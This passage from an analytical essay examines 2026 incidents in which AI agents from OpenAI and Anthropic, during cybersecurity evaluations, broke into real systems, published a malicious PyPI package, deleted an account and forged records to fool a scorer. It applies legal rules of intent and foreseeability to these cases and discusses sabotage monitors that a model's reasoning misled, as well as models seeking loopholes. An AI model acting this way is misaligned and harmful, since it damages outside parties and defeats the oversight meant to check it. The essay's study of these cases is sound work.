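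Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more text than they could read, so they left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under the label "isolated diagnostics", the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. They also could not question the model behind the other 95% because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as an internal prototype. The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

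### Four break-ins by Claude models

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which describes four cases in which Claude models doing similar exercises attacked real systems. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The instructions also did not say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

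- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, expecting its practice target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It broke into a neighbouring system and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
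- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried to give up eight times, but the command to quit did not work, and it broke into somebody else's machine.

Anthropic had described the first three incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought they were closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew this explanation, saying it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

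In the second investigation, researchers also stopped the transcripts at various points and asked the models questions. They used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words, though the output can contain made-up details. They also edited the transcripts and reran the models to see whether their actions changed, much like the causal tests in which researchers guarantee a result and watch what the agent does.

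The researchers added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. The share of replies saying the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It refrained from uploading the package by its original route only when told outright that the server was a live host on the public internet. If the model had found the attack acceptable because it believed it was in a simulation, growing doubt should have made it more cautious. It seems to have been willing to risk harming real people, though not to go ahead when the harm was certain.

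Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly classified about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, but the comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The original model had been told that there was no internet access, a fair reason to suspect a simulation, and the copies had not. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, a question the original model often did not address.

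Opus 4.7, by contrast, said in 89% of replies when asked during the attack that the company was real, and in 75% that it had permission. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access cut its rate of interacting with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Its belief that it had permission therefore affected its behaviour, though it had almost never checked that belief.

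The research model spent about 50,000 tokens, or word fragments, working out whether the internet was real, and reached the wrong answer. It stopped when it recognised the company, but only 5.5% of reruns from that point stopped within ten actions. When the researchers gave it a way to quit the task without penalty, it quit in every rerun soon after losing its target. Anthropic is judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate separately.

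### The incidents under the four rules

The table shows which harms to outsiders each rule would count.

| Incident | Goal-only | Intention | Foresight | Foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents | None | Break-in and theft of data | The same, plus any disruption they expected | All |
| Mythos 5 | None | Misuse of PyPI and the firm's database, unless it believed they were simulated | The same, plus the other installations, with the same exception | All |
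| Research model | None | Break-in, unless it believed the target was simulated | The same | All |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Break-in and use of the data, unless it believed it had permission | The same, plus other damage it expected | All |
| Early Opus 4.6 | None | Break-in, unless it believed it had permission | The same | All |

The argument that the OpenAI agents intended only to gain access, and that Hugging Face's lack of consent was a side effect, would also excuse most burglars. Some of the agents had first asked for access to private datasets and would have accepted permission, but most burglars would also accept the goods as a gift.

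A sincere mistake can excuse a model under both the intention rule and the foresight rule, so an investigator has to find out what the model believed. The foreseeability rule avoids this problem because it depends on what a reasonable agent would have foreseen. The copies of Mythos 5 that judged the evidence on its own are a rough substitute for that agent.

### What recklessness can mean for a model

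Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if they also consciously disregard the risk, so someone who never noticed it is at most negligent.

Mythos 5 comes closest to the legal meaning early in its attack. It wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet", and then that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but it went on to decide that it was probably in a simulation. When researchers paused the transcript shortly after Mythos 5 committed to the plan, it acknowledged possible real effects in up to 88% of replies. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to near zero. A person who talked himself out of recognizing a danger in this way would get little credit for later believing there was none.

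Inertia may explain some of this behavior. A reminder to attack only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when given immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier. Anthropic also found no evidence in the model's reasoning that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Opus 4.7 thought it had permission, but when researchers asked it to put probabilities on what the system was, it gave an average of 25% to the system belonging to a real company unconnected with the exercise. Anyone who attacks a company while believing there is a one in four chance that it never agreed is reckless in the legal sense. But the model may not have considered the risk until the researchers asked, and in that case it looks only negligent.

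Anthropic's own definition is easier to measure against because it describes behaviour. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates help a developer decide which model to worry about. They are weaker evidence that a model is willing to hurt people, since a model that thinks it is in a simulation during these tests is correct.

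### Written reasoning as evidence of motive

Findings from 2025 were already mixed on whether models' written reasoning reveals what they are doing. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes how simple monitoring of this reasoning caught models cheating on tests while aware that users would not want this. But in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning.

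The OpenAI agents worked hard to forge the record of their actions and fool the scorer. At least 96 transcripts contain forged entries, mostly small tests. Yet the agents made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. The lack of disguise makes the agents' admissions that the attack was out of bounds more believable.

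Anthropic gave the transcript of Mythos 5's actions to an automated monitor designed to catch sabotage. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when it was promised that its answer would stay private, compared with 13% without that promise.

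Written reasoning deserves more trust when it counts against a model than when it excuses one, as with a human suspect's statements. Even an admission is less reliable if a questioner prompted it. When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had given it permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. It may have known this all along, or the question may have led it to that answer. Reasoning that doesn't mention deception is also weak evidence that there was none. The OpenAI agents rarely wrote about deceiving humans, but the label "isolated diagnostics" would have deceived any human who believed it.

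### Holding the developer to what it could foresee

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents' attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A coalition of 15 states had already complained of poor safeguards and oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. For OpenAI, the attack was an unwanted side effect of a test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know its agents were carrying it out. A rule that covers only harm a developer actually foresaw might therefore clear OpenAI where a rule that also covers harm it could reasonably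 have foreseen would not.

California's best evidence is what happened beforehand. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since at least May. On 26 June agents gained full control of the software server, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw and wiped the server. It approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were using the server to communicate again.

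After all that, OpenAI could easily have foreseen more misuse of the server. It can reply that cheating inside its own systems is very different from hundreds of agents attacking another company. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Under negligence law, usually only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. A court that borrowed this approach would probably favour California.

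Such lawsuits may make companies less candid. Wijk and colleagues worried that even their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate, and a developer that expects the findings to be used in court has more reason to refuse. This seems a better reason to make investigations compulsory than to shield developers from liability.

### Risky agents without intentions

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed a general version of this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). They argue that current AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do, so laws that require a guilty mind could leave nobody liable for the harm these programs cause. They would instead hold the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards, such as taking reasonable care to reduce risk.

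This proposal would spare a court from deciding whether Mythos 5 really believed it was in a simulation. Their description of AI has held up less well. The OpenAI agents searched for credentials, divided up the work and looked for new routes when Hugging Face blocked them, which matches much of the role Bratman thought intentions play in planning. But the proposal still applies, because a company should take care whether or not its agents have intentions.

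An objective standard is less useful for preventing the next incident. It treats Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 alike, even though a notice forbidding access mostly stopped one, and strong hints that the internet was real did not stop the other. A developer needs to know about that difference to fix either model. For wrongs that require intent, such as fraud, a court would also have to look for intent in a human or decide the case without it.

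### Rules about means

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models restricts what they may do to reach a goal. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. A model that followed this requirement would have reported that its ExploitGym task was impossible. An evaluator could check whether the model had broken a rule without having to determine its final goal.

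Anthropic's experience suggests that training can teach models to accept failure when they can't complete a task honestly. It built exercises that had no honest solution and rewarded models for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained on a wider set of these exercises had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of the exercises out of the released model's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Its staff also found the version trained without them more usable, though that version differed in other ways too. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

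Stating a rule is not enough, since the OpenAI agents knew the rules of their task and spent days trying to get around them. Opus 4.7 could have accepted Microsoft's rule and still attacked, because it thought it had permission. Models also look for loopholes. Anthropic flagged some of Mythos 5's training episodes for biased reasoning. In 42% of those episodes, the model argued that the tests would not check for a violation, and in 13% it argued that a shortcut was within the letter of the rules. A rule about means also does little to prevent accidents, such as Opus 4.6 cutting off its own target. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

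### Measuring intent for legal use

Other scholars want courts to keep asking about intent, but to look for it in how developers built the system. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using a system's goals as evidence of its developers' intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what they could foresee, and its safety design as evidence of the care they took. Rewarding a system for evading copyright protection is direct evidence of intent to infringe. Telling a system to maximise engagement at all costs points to recklessness or negligence if it then produces addictive content.

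This approach is attractive because lawyers can demand reward functions and logs as evidence, and no court has to treat a machine as a person. But in the Hugging Face incident, the first test gives much the same answer as the goal-only rule, because OpenAI assigned a harmless goal. The second test has to account for timing. An agent's written statement that its attack is out of bounds shows that the system could recognise the problem, but OpenAI could not have read that statement before the attack began. The safety design would probably matter most, and a court can assess it without a theory of the agent's intent.

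*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes measuring how far a system behaves like an intentional agent, so that regulators can match oversight to the result. Evaluators would score purpose, foresight, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence from 0 to 4 and take the average. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for the rest averages 3.2, which puts it one level below the top, although a persistent agent that cannot foresee what it might damage may need more supervision than one that can. The paper partly allows for this by suggesting separate limits for each trait.

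They say that nobody has validated the test and that systems could game it. The test also measures a general capacity, not the purpose of a particular act. From a high score, a court could infer that an agent was capable of planning a break-in, but not whether it knew the company was real.
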